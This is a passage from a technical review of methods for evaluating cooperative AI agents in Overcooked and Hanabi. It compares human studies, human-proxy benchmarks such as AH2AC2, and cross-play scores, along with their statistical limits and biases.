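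In Counter Circuit, COLE scored 76 points, equal to nearly four soups or about eleven onions, but its teams averaged fewer than two constructive hand-overs of any kind. People also ranked the agents differently from a human proxy. With the proxy, HSP came first in this layout and COLE came joint last.

Few hand-overs do not necessarily mean poor teamwork. Two cooks who make separate soups and keep out of each other's way are coordinating, but this measure does not count this as coordination. It may also count an onion that someone put down for no particular reason as an "offer". Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some participants preferred to work alone. Still, the study establishes that teammates can achieve a high return while relying very little on each other.

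Biswas and colleagues also trained three of the methods with an extra reward for constructive hand-overs. The agents' hand-overs increased, but their returns stayed about the same, so comparing returns alone would not reveal the change in behavior.

### What people's ratings add, and what they miss

People's ratings only partly fill the gap. In the Counter Circuit games, the agents ignored at least 70% of offers, yet participants gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to work with it, and 3.31 to the statement that it attempted to work with them. Both averages are significantly above the neutral 3 (p=.003 and p=.006).

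The significance tests overstate the strength of the result because they treat 169 ratings from at most 31 people as independent. But even if the true average ratings were exactly neutral, they would not show how often the agents had ignored an onion, because a person busy with a one-minute game may not notice that an onion is still on the counter.

Written comments can reveal faults that scores and ratings miss. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi had the best average score and the best ratings on every question that Sarkar and colleagues asked, but one participant wrote that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". Sarkar and colleagues traced this to the agent's lack of memory, which means it can abandon a convention it settled on with the person earlier in the game.

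### When people cover for an agent

When people work around an agent's habits, as some did in Carroll and colleagues' Cramped Room tests, they can make the agent look better than it is.

Biswas and colleagues paired the same four agents in Counter Circuit with a simple script that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner to collect. With the script, COLE averaged 36 points and MEP 43, while HSP and FCP scored zero. With people, HSP averaged 41 points and FCP 23. A person whose onions go uncollected can pick them up again and carry them to the pot, which the script never does. Or some participants may never have tried passing onions. Either way, the human scores give little sign of HSP and FCP's failure with the script.

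In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, the study that introduced COLE, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed something similar in Coordination Ring, where MEP always went round the kitchen anticlockwise. People soon learned to fit in with it and rated it slightly above COLE, which varied its route and got in their way more often. Li and colleagues think participants mistook MEP's fixed habit for understanding and contribution. As evidence, they note that MEP did worse with a human proxy, which cannot learn MEP's route.

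The participants may have had a point, though. A predictable partner is easier to work with, and people who use an agent regularly will have time to learn its habits. If adaptation is part of normal use, there is no reason to remove it from the score. The objection is stronger when the eventual users will be distracted or use the agent only once, because they may not adapt as readily as paid participants giving a game their full attention.

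Evaluators can keep people as partners and measure the burden on them separately. *Who is Helping Whom?* counts hand-overs, while *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a standard workload questionnaire on how demanding and hurried the task felt and how hard the person had to work. A scripted partner, which will not compensate for the agent's weaknesses, is also easy to add to a human study.

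### What a human study can detect

Play with people is only useful if a study involves enough of them to tell agents apart, and the designs differ a good deal.

Li and colleagues recruited 148 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and kept 130, leaving out people who gave incomplete answers or marked everything zero. They randomly assigned each participant one of four alternatives to COLE: self-play, population-based training, FCP or MEP. Each participant then played two one-minute games in each of five layouts, one with COLE and one with that alternative.

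Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 participants through Prolific. Each played 20 games of 40 seconds in two layouts. Four games were solo, and across the other 16 each participant played with all four agents.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* tested TALENTS, an agent that estimates which of several learned strategies its partner is following and updates its estimate during play. Adapting this way takes time, so the 119 online participants played longer games, of four minutes each. Each participant played three games in the same layout, one with TALENTS and one with each of two comparison agents. The games used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and timed orders.

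Suppose the same $n$ people play with two agents, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between their two scores. The smallest true difference that the study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% level, is roughly

$$\delta\approx\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Study | People analysed | Games with agents, per person | Agents each person met | Smallest detectable difference |
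|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 130 | 10 of 1 minute | COLE and one of four others | 0.49σ between COLE and one alternative |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | 16 of 40 seconds | All four | 0.56σ |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | About 86 for scores, 64 for ratings | 3 of 4 minutes | All three | 0.30σ for scores, 0.35σ for ratings |
| Biswas and colleagues | 31 | 16 of 1 minute | 16 partners, from four methods | 0.50σ |

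Li and colleagues had the largest sample, more than five times the size of Sarkar and colleagues', but the two studies could detect differences of similar size because only about 32 people in the larger one met any one alternative. Comparing two of the alternatives with each other is harder because different people played with each. The difference would have to be about 0.7σ to be detected.

Li and colleagues published no significance tests for their human results. COLE had higher average returns in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Participants also preferred it to every alternative, with average ratings between 0.68 (over MEP) and 0.88 (over self-play) on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The margin over self-play is large, but it is hard to tell how reliable the margin over MEP is without a measure of how much the ratings varied.

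Sarkar and colleagues found clear differences with only 25 people because the gaps were big. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi teams delivered 3.68 soups on average, compared with 2.48 for the next best agent (p<.001). Based on those figures, the study could have detected a gap of a little under one soup per game, but it might well have missed smaller improvements.

TALENTS scored significantly higher than both rivals (F(2,166)=5.76, p=.003). The study also reports significantly better subjective ratings than both, but it gives individual tests, for fluency (p=.02) and trust (p=.04), only against the rival trained directly as a best response to a pool of partners.

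Comparing an agent with a human partner also needs careful design. Sarkar and colleagues found that people did better with CoMeDi than with an expert human player, who averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring (p=.045), and described this as surpassing human-level performance. But the expert played in person with a separate group of eight people, who had already played with all the agents. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the partner's ability from differences in the group, the setting and the amount of practice, and it includes only one expert.

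*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a better study design for Hanabi. Each of 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. Each participant's games with a person are the baseline for their games with the agents.

### Cost and repeatability

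The payments in these studies are modest. Sarkar and colleagues paid $10.33 per person, or about $260 in total. The TALENTS participants received between $7 and $10 each, or no more than $1,200 in total.

Time with people is limited. The 119 TALENTS participants played for at most 24 hours in total, while the agent trained for 40 million time steps, which would take 46 days of continuous play at the game's speed of ten steps per second. People can test a few finished agents, but not every version tried during development. This is a good reason to choose candidates first with methods that take less of people's time, but the chosen agents still need to be tested with people.

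Repeating a human study is also harder than rerunning a simulation, because it requires new people. Li and colleagues made this easier by releasing their experiment platform, and Biswas and colleagues built their study partly on that work. The two studies agree where they overlap. Students in both Shanghai and Arizona scored higher with COLE than with MEP or FCP in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. In the Arizona study, HSP, which Li and colleagues had not tested with people, narrowly beat COLE in Forced Coordination.

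That is encouraging, although both groups were students. It is also weak evidence about the original Fictitious Co-Play agent, because Li and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. A score with people applies to the particular trained agent that was tested, and may not carry over to another with the same name.

### Which people

Critics can fairly complain that these participants are unrepresentative. In both student samples, at least two-thirds of participants were men. Just over half of the Shanghai students had never played Overcooked, and 64% of the Arizona students were unfamiliar with it. Unrepresentative people still adapt, misunderstand and have preferences in ways that a model may not, but this only supports a claim about those players, and their average may not hold for others.

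Hanabi scores can depend heavily on which group the players are drawn from. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that pairs of people on the website Hanab.live averaged 17 points, while the best average for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15. Some of this gap may reflect practice rather than a weakness in the agent, because people who play on a dedicated website may be much more practised than those who volunteer for an experiment. Bard and colleagues also observed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so an average over finished games may be too high.

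Researchers change the sample again when they exclude participants, as Carroll and colleagues did. An agent in ordinary use will also meet the kinds of people researchers exclude. The degrees of freedom in the TALENTS tests imply that about 28% of participants are missing from the analysis of scores and 46% from the analysis of ratings. The stated reasons were inactivity during the game and failed attention checks. Sarkar and colleagues warned participants that they might reject anyone who consistently failed to score.

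Even with no exclusions, how much each way of playing counts depends on who is in the sample. Sarkar and colleagues identified the convention that each person followed most often. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people followed the same one, three followed another and two followed a third. In Cramped Room, the split was 16, eight and one. Weighting every person equally gives one convention 80% of the weight in Coordination Ring and 64% in Cramped Room. A habit shared by 4% of the population would be missing from about 36% of samples of 25 people.

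A group with more practice, or from a place with different habits, could have a different mixture, and as in the lever game, that might change which agent scores best. Human partners are therefore a partner set like any other, and a score with them needs a description of where they came from, how well they knew the game, how much they practised with each agent, what they were paid to do, and who was left out.

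That description should also include the conditions of play. In the TALENTS study, people managed only three or four actions in the time the game allowed for ten, so the researchers slowed the agents down to match. They suspect this hindered the agents' long-term planning. At full speed, the agents might have received different scores from the same people.

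## The case for scoring against models of people

A human proxy could spare researchers from recruiting new people for every test. If the proxy reproduces the conventions and typical mistakes of the people whose games it was trained on, an agent's score with it should be close to the agent's score with those people. The proxy can also play thousands of games at little cost, and its play isn't affected by the agents it played with earlier, so every agent faces the same test.

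This argument depends on how good the model is. The 2019 Overcooked proxy, cloned from a handful of games per kitchen, gave the argument little support. The best support so far comes from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), a 2025 benchmark for two- and three-player Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues built its proxies from 147,621 human games.

### Why copying people was not enough

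The games come from the website hanab.live. The 101,096 two-player games have an average score of 23.09 out of 25, and the 46,525 three-player games average 22.94.

Dizdarević and colleagues began with behaviour cloning. Their clones are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the game so far and give a probability for each possible next move. They shuffled the five colours during training so that a clone would not learn to treat red differently from blue. They kept the version of each clone that scored highest in self-play.

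Even with this much data, the clones played much worse than the people they copied. The two-player clones averaged about 19 points in self-play, and the three-player clones about 5 and 7. Most of the shortfall came from games in which the clones made three wrong plays and so scored zero. This happened in 11% and 18% of games for the two-player clones, and in 76% and 66% for the three-player clones. When the three-player clones avoided this, they usually played well, averaging about 21 points.

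A clone learns only from positions that people reached. One odd move can lead to a position unlike any in the data, where the clone's next move is closer to a guess and can take the game further from the data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes the same weakness in Overcooked clones.

The choice of games may have made this worse. The lowest score is 1 in the two-player data and 2 in the three-player data, which suggests that games lost on three wrong plays are missing, along with what those players did as things went wrong.

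Dizdarević and colleagues therefore added a second stage, human-data-regularised reinforcement learning. The proxy starts as a copy of the clone and improves through self-play, with a penalty for leaving the clone's style of play. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{BC}(\cdot\mid\tau)\,\big\|\,\pi^{HP}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid\tau)\big).$$

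The first term falls as the proxy learns to earn more in self-play. IPPO is independent PPO, in which each player learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. The second term compares two sets of move probabilities after the same history $\tau$: those of the frozen clone, $\pi^{BC}$, and those of the proxy, $\pi^{HP}_{\theta}$. The comparison is a KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_a \pi^{BC}(a\mid\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi^{BC}(a\mid\tau)}{\pi^{HP}_{\theta}(a\mid\tau)},$$

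which is zero when the two agree and becomes large when the proxy abandons moves that the clone thinks likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between scoring well and staying close to human play.

They trained two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The share of zero-score games fell below 0.4% for all four proxies. Average self-play scores with two players rose to 22.55 and 22.97, close to the human average. The three-player scores rose to 20.88 and 21.21 but were still about two points below the human average.

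Yang and colleagues used the opposite order in Overcooked, training an agent by self-play first and then adjusting it with human data. The agent already knew how to play the game, so it could use the scarce human games to learn how people fall short of good play.

### How closely the proxies follow human play

Even a little reinforcement learning might replace human habits with more effective ones. To check for this, Dizdarević and colleagues had the proxies predict moves in human games held out of training. In two-player games, the proxy's top-ranked move matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. The person's move was among the proxy's top four 95% of the time, which matters because a Hanabi position often allows several reasonable moves. In three-player games, the proxies matched 44% of moves and the clones 51%.

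A separate two-player experiment shows what the penalty does. Starting from one clone, which predicted 67% of moves, they trained agents that differed only in $\lambda$:

| Penalty weight λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games in 5,000 | Zero-score games in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 1,564 | 3 |
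| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without the penalty, the agent stopped making wrong plays in threes but drifted away from human conventions, and it then did badly with the clone it had started from. With a very strong penalty, the clone's collapses began to return. A penalty of around 0.2 keeps most of the human habits and almost none of the failures, so the method works as intended. The evaluator still has to choose the penalty's strength, and each choice produces a slightly different partner.

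The proxies also cooperate with the clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself but 18.92 beside two proxies. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 beside two proxies. This is good evidence that the penalty preserved the clone's conventions, but it is not independent evidence that the proxies resemble people, because the penalty trains them to agree with the clones.

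The proxies also match people closely on two behavioural averages. In two-player games, people knew 44% of the colours and ranks of the cards they played, and the two proxies knew 43% and 44%. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. These are weak checks, because players with quite different conventions could share both averages.

Dizdarević and colleagues went through one self-play game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the conventions used on hanab.live. They describe most of the eight lapses as human-like confusions between conventions. Three are harder to see that way, because they involve the same player repeatedly failing to play a blue 3 after its partner had signalled it.

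### Hidden partners and a single run

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server. They released 3,079 of the human games for anyone to train on and withheld the rest. An entrant registers an experiment in advance and then gets one run of 1,000 games for each number of players. The server sends the agent only what a player in its seat could see, and posts the result on a public leaderboard when the run ends. AH2AC2's documentation page, *Evaluation*, also describes a practice key with unlimited use, but the practice partners move at random, so entrants can't use it to learn about the proxies.

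The proxies are secret because an entrant who could train with them might score highly by learning to exploit flaws that no person shares. Yang and colleagues point out that training an agent as a best response to a human model rewards it for exploiting the model's errors, by steering play towards situations that would not arise between people. Registration and automatic posting also make it harder to test many versions of an agent and publish only the luckiest score.

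Averaging over a thousand games gives a standard error of at most 0.4 points, because scores between 0 and 25 cannot have a standard deviation above 12.5. Few human studies are nearly that precise. But this precision applies to one trained agent, not to the method that produced it. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested four separately trained self-play agents with the AH2AC2 proxies. Their average was 13.60 with a standard error of 1.54, which implies a standard deviation of about three points between training runs. The leaderboard's self-play entry comes from a single run.

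Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether scores are repeatable. The proxies averaged 22.76 when paired with themselves in 2025, but 23.80 in the *Coding Agents* tests of 2026. Off-Belief Learning, the top entrant on the original leaderboard, fell from 21.04 to 19.70 in the later tests. Those tests used four versions of that agent, which might explain some of its drop but not the proxies' rise. Either the proxies or the way they were run had changed, so scores from the two papers should not be combined in one ranking.

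### The first leaderboard

The two-player results from 2025 are below. "Prediction loss", from an optional part of the challenge, measures how badly an agent predicts moves in unseen human games, so lower is better.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reference: human proxies with themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |
| *Reference: best response to a clone of the full data* | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |
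| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Human-data-regularised agent, released games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Off-Belief Learning ranked first on the leaderboard without any human data. It trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. At the first level, the reference policy moves at random, so the agent takes hints only literally. Each later level uses the previous level's policy as the reference, which lets conventions build on those literal meanings. The leaderboard entry is at the fourth level.

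The best response to a clone scored 22.59 when the clone was trained on the full collection and 19.41 when it was trained on the released games. Having less data hurt the method behind the proxies more. The agent it produced from the released games averaged only 12.76. A proxy of this kind is therefore easy to use but needs a very large record of human play to build, and few games have a website with a hundred thousand recorded matches.

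The mean and the median can give different impressions of the same agent. Other-Play, which trains agents to avoid conventions that depend on arbitrary labels such as particular colours, averaged 13.91 but had a median of 19. It often cooperated well, scoring 19 or more in at least half its games, but it also failed badly in many others, since the weaker half must have averaged less than 9. Fictitious Co-Play had almost the same mean but a median of 16. Which agent did better depends on how much a failed game should count.

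Dizdarević and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 5.43 in two-player games, or 9.91 when given a description of the conventions. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they were unreliable even then. They come from only 100 games, and the three-player rules prompt printed with the study gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives, when the game has eight hint tokens and three lives. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model averaged 14.2 in two-player self-play with a simple prompt, compared with 6 in another benchmark. Teams in that study kept their points after losing all their lives, which AH2AC2 does not allow.

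Much stronger language-model results followed in November 2026. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, a language model spends up to two hours writing a program that plays Hanabi and improving it through self-play. The program then plays the test games without the model's help. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.34 with the AH2AC2 proxies, about the same as the 19.70 that Off-Belief Learning scored in the same tests.

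A hybrid scored higher still, at 21.75. It is a neural network trained by self-play, with an extra reward for choosing the same moves as a program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote using a written description of the players' conventions. The proxies were trained in a similar way, but with a model trained to imitate human games in place of the program.

These tests also support the main argument for human proxies. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes a training method that keeps an agent's choices more random during learning. The method set a record for cooperation between separately trained Hanabi agents. In the *Coding Agents* tests, agents trained this way averaged 24.43 with one another but 11.64 with the AH2AC2 proxies, a drop that nobody could have found from games among the agents alone.

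### One community's conventions

Every game used to build the proxies follows the H-Group conventions, a published system that many hanab.live players learn. An agent could score well with the proxies because its play suits that system but still do badly with people who have never heard of it.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, give an idea of how much these players leave unsaid. For each card played, they calculated how likely the play was to fail given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, and compared the average with the actual failure rate. Pairs of people on hanab.live failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. In an older study conducted outside the website, people paired with AI agents failed 16.4 points less often than predicted. Fukushima and colleagues expect convention use on hanab.live to be towards the upper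 end of the range, and say the site is not a sample of casual play.

Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques, not a single strategy. Players combine them differently depending on their skill, often within one game, so the data contain a variety of styles.

The data is varied, but the proxies may not preserve that variety. Each player count has only two proxies, both trained on everyone's pooled games and then improved by self-play, which rewards a model for coordinating with copies of itself. Dizdarević and colleagues found that the proxies scored consistently with one another and took this as a sign that they had converged on compatible strategies. An entrant may therefore face two partners that play in much the same way.

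Further evidence comes from the Will-Hanabi bot, a program by members of the Hanabi community that follows the beginners' level of the same conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* paired its agents with both this bot and the AH2AC2 proxies:

| Agent | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (GPT-6 Astra) | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 19.70 | 5.19 |
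| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |

Off-Belief Learning and the Fable programs score about the same with the proxies but differ by almost ten points with the bot. Giving Fable the written conventions raised its score with the bot by more than five points but did not help with the proxies. These results support the reply that H-Group play is not one strategy, and they weaken the claim that the proxies can represent everyone who plays that way. The bot is not a person either, so the table cannot show which partner is the better guide to human play. *Coding Agents* warns against treating its scores as evidence of effective coordination with people in real settings.

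Anyone building a similar proxy today would also have to make sure that the players are human. Of 1,055 completed two-player games that Fukushima and colleagues took from hanab.live in February 2026, 457 included a verified bot. The AH2AC2 data are older and may contain a quite different share of such games.

### What a proxy does with a stranger

A model can predict people well and still be a poor stand-in for them. The clone trained on the released games had the lowest prediction loss of any entrant and the lowest score. The best response to that clone predicted human moves very badly and came second. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that an agent can play compatibly with people without predicting their moves accurately.

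The same gap affects the proxies. Prediction tests use positions that pairs of people reached. In the challenge, a proxy plays with an unfamiliar agent, whose odd hints can lead to positions that no human pair would produce. The human games offer little guidance there, and the penalty keeps the proxy close to a clone whose own predictions are unreliable in those positions. That leaves the reward from self-play, which teaches the proxy what works with a copy of itself. A person whose hints had been misread twice might abandon a convention and give only obvious hints. None of the published checks shows whether a proxy would do the same.

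Dizdarević and colleagues answer that a proxy with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour during a game. It remembers its partner's actions, so after an unexpected move it can take into account that the partner is using a different convention. Memory does make this possible, but the proxies learned from players who shared a convention system and then from self-play. They had little practice with partners who used other conventions, so there is no particular reason to expect them to respond as a person would. They also start every game afresh, while people learn an agent's habits over several games.

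Only games between people and proxies can settle this. Dizdarević and colleagues call such games the ultimate validation but leave them to future work. They propose comparing how well people play with a proxy and with another person.

The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which tested two related Hanabi agents, under disguised usernames, with real people. One was a best response to a cloned model, and the other, piKL3, used search while staying close to human play. Across all participants, both agents were better partners than human experts with over 500 hours of practice.

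Agents built around human data can work well with people they have never met, which a good proxy must be able to do. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts, although there were few games in each group. The AH2AC2 proxies stand in for practised players who average 23 points, the group in which the earlier agents were furthest from replacing a human partner.

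## The case for scoring against independently trained agents

A developer who has no human games from which to build a proxy can still train ten agents with the same method, changing only the random seed, and see how well they play together. This test, called cross-play, doesn't need human volunteers either.

Hu and colleagues used cross-play in 2020 to test agents for Hanabi. They argued that if agents from separate runs of one method fail to coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents built in another way, "let alone humans". They called cross-play an easy-to-run proxy for how well a method's agents might play with people, and considered good cross-play results necessary for playing well with people they haven't met before.

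Scoring against independently trained agents takes little of people's time, but training the agents takes substantial computing. According to *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, training a single two-player Hanabi agent takes more than 40 hours on a modern graphics processor, and more than 240 hours with Off-Belief Learning. But a developer who has trained a dozen agents can test 66 different pairs.

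Scoring well with agents from other runs of the same method proves little about how an agent will do with other partners, though scoring badly with them is a bad sign. Runs of one method share their code, most of their settings and usually their network design, so the agents they produce are about the easiest unfamiliar partners for one another. The self-play bot that Hu and colleagues used for comparison in their human test averaged 20.99 points out of 25 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board-game club.

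Even the "necessary" part can have exceptions. Two agents that each wait for the other to commit may get stuck, although either would do well with a partner that commits first. An agent may also do poorly with copies of itself because it never trained with them. Gessler and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low self-play scores of their Fictitious Co-Play agents, which train only with a fixed pool of other partners.

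### Reading a cross-play matrix

Take $S$ agents trained by one method and have each of them play with all the others and with a copy of itself. Write $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ for the team return with agent $i$ in the first seat and agent $j$ in the second. The results fill a table with $S$ rows and $S$ columns, called the cross-play matrix. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, summarise it with two averages:

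$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}J(\pi_i,\pi_i),\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

$\overline{SP}$ is the average of the diagonal entries, where each agent plays with its own copy, and $\overline{XP}$ is the average of the remaining entries, where different agents play together. The difference between them, $\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}$, is the self-play to cross-play gap. A small gap means that agents do about as well with each other as with their own copies. It doesn't show that they do well, because agents that never score a point also have a gap of zero.

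Hu and colleagues compared four methods for training agents to play Hanabi. The first was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the best self-play learner for the game at the time. The second, AUX, added a side task to SAD in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. The other two added the researchers' own method, Other-Play, to SAD and to AUX. They trained 12 agents with each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and played 10,000 games per pairing.

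| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Anyone who looked only at self-play would call these methods equally good. In cross-play they range from almost total failure to near-perfect teamwork.

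The last column shows how much one agent can lower an average. Removing the worst SAD + AUX agent raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09. Each of the twelve agents takes part in a sixth of the pairings, so that agent must have averaged about half a point with the other eleven, which mostly coordinate well with each other. Wolski and colleagues point out that when every agent plays with every other, the same agents appear in many pairings, so the pairings are not independent and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. They compute their intervals from an estimate that uses each seed in only one pairing per implementation.

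### How Other-Play works

To stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels, Other-Play needs a list $\Phi$ of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, renaming the colours doesn't change the game, so the list contains all 120 orderings of the five colours.

Where self-play maximises the return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ of two policies trained together, Other-Play looks for

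$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy with its labels shuffled. In practice, each player sees the colours in its own random order in every training game. A convention such as "a blue hint means play your first card" stops paying, because the partner may see that blue as red.

Hu and colleagues proved that this objective equals the return when both players start from one policy and each independently relabels it at random. Two designers who have to break ties separately are in the same position. In the lever game, Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever.

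Shuffling the colours can leave in place conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent trained this way used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. The developer also has to know the symmetries in advance, which is easy in Hanabi but harder in Overcooked, where Gessler and colleagues found that they differ between kitchen layouts.

Strict zero-shot coordination assumes that different people design the agents, but researchers almost always write one implementation and vary the seed. To test whether this shortcut inflates scores, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative card game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. Wolski and colleagues trained eight agents with each version and discarded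 the 11 versions whose self-play scores averaged below 5. In the remaining versions, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

That supports the shortcut for one method in one game. But one team chose all the variations, and separate teams might also interpret a method's description differently.

### Partners from other algorithms

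The designers may not agree on an algorithm at all. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, therefore distinguish two scores for an algorithm $\alpha$. Intra-algorithm cross-play is the kind described so far, in which both agents come from $\alpha$. Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs an agent from $\alpha$ with one from a different algorithm $\beta$:

$$J_{\text{intra}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_j\sim\alpha}\big[J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\big],\qquad J_{\text{inter}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i\sim\alpha,\;\pi_j\sim\beta\neq\alpha}\big[J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\big].$$

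Lucas and Allen also introduced a training method, Any-Play, to improve the second score. At the start of each training game, one player receives a secret random number. The other player tries to guess the number from how its partner plays, and both earn a bonus when the guess is good. The first player therefore learns many distinguishable styles, and the second learns to cooperate with all of them. Only the second player is tested afterward.

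Researchers collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and ran 2,500 games for each pairing, almost 41 million in total. IQL and VDN in the table are older self-play methods.

| Algorithm | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
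| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Off-Belief Learning scored highest when paired with agents trained with the same algorithm and lowest when paired with agents trained with other algorithms. Adding Other-Play to SAD + AUX raised its score by more than four points in same-algorithm pairings but did not raise it in pairings with other algorithms. Any-Play scored highest with other algorithms, despite having the lowest self-play scores.

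Lucas and Allen report a correlation of only 0.24 between the two kinds of cross-play, but almost all of that weakness is due to one algorithm, Off-Belief Learning. Across the other eight algorithms, the correlation is 0.95. The sibling test was a good guide to those eight algorithms' scores in this pool, but not to the score of Off-Belief Learning, which had passed the test perfectly. Most of the eight are variants of SAD, so they are not independent evidence.

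A training method can pass either because its agents play in a way that many partners can follow or because every run leads to the same policy. Off-Belief Learning was designed to do the second, and Lucas and Allen suspect that this explains its fall, because nothing leads other algorithms to that policy. In an extreme case, a training program that always used the same random seed would produce identical agents, so its gap would be zero whatever odd conventions they had learned.

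The second score also has a weakness, because it depends on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen obtained from earlier work, 92 were built on VDN and 74 of those also used SAD, while only five came from Off-Belief Learning. A method related to VDN therefore had many partners built in a similar way. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools cannot be compared and that the choice of pool can bias scores towards a class of algorithms.

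They tried to correct for one such bias by using only IQL, VDN and SAD agents as partners, since none of these was designed to play with strangers. Every method then scored badly, from 7.4 for SAD + AUX + Any-Play down to 1.0 for Off-Belief Learning. It is hard to tell how much higher any single agent could have scored, because the partners average only between 4.5 and 11.9 with other agents trained with the same algorithm, and there is no best response to compare with.

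Three years later, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* repeated the test with a pool that included rule-based bots and several levels of Off-Belief Learning. Off-Belief Learning's score again dropped, but only from 23.9 to 13.5. An Other-Play agent scored 16.4 and an Any-Play agent 16.1. Off-Belief Learning also topped the first AH2AC2 leaderboard. Its earlier score of 5.2 measures how well it plays with one collection of agents, most of them closely related to each other.

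### What the gap measures

Gessler and colleagues list two possible causes of a large gap besides incompatible conventions. Some training runs may have turned out badly, or the agents may have compatible conventions but coordinate poorly in situations they never met in training, such as a plate left on an unusual counter.

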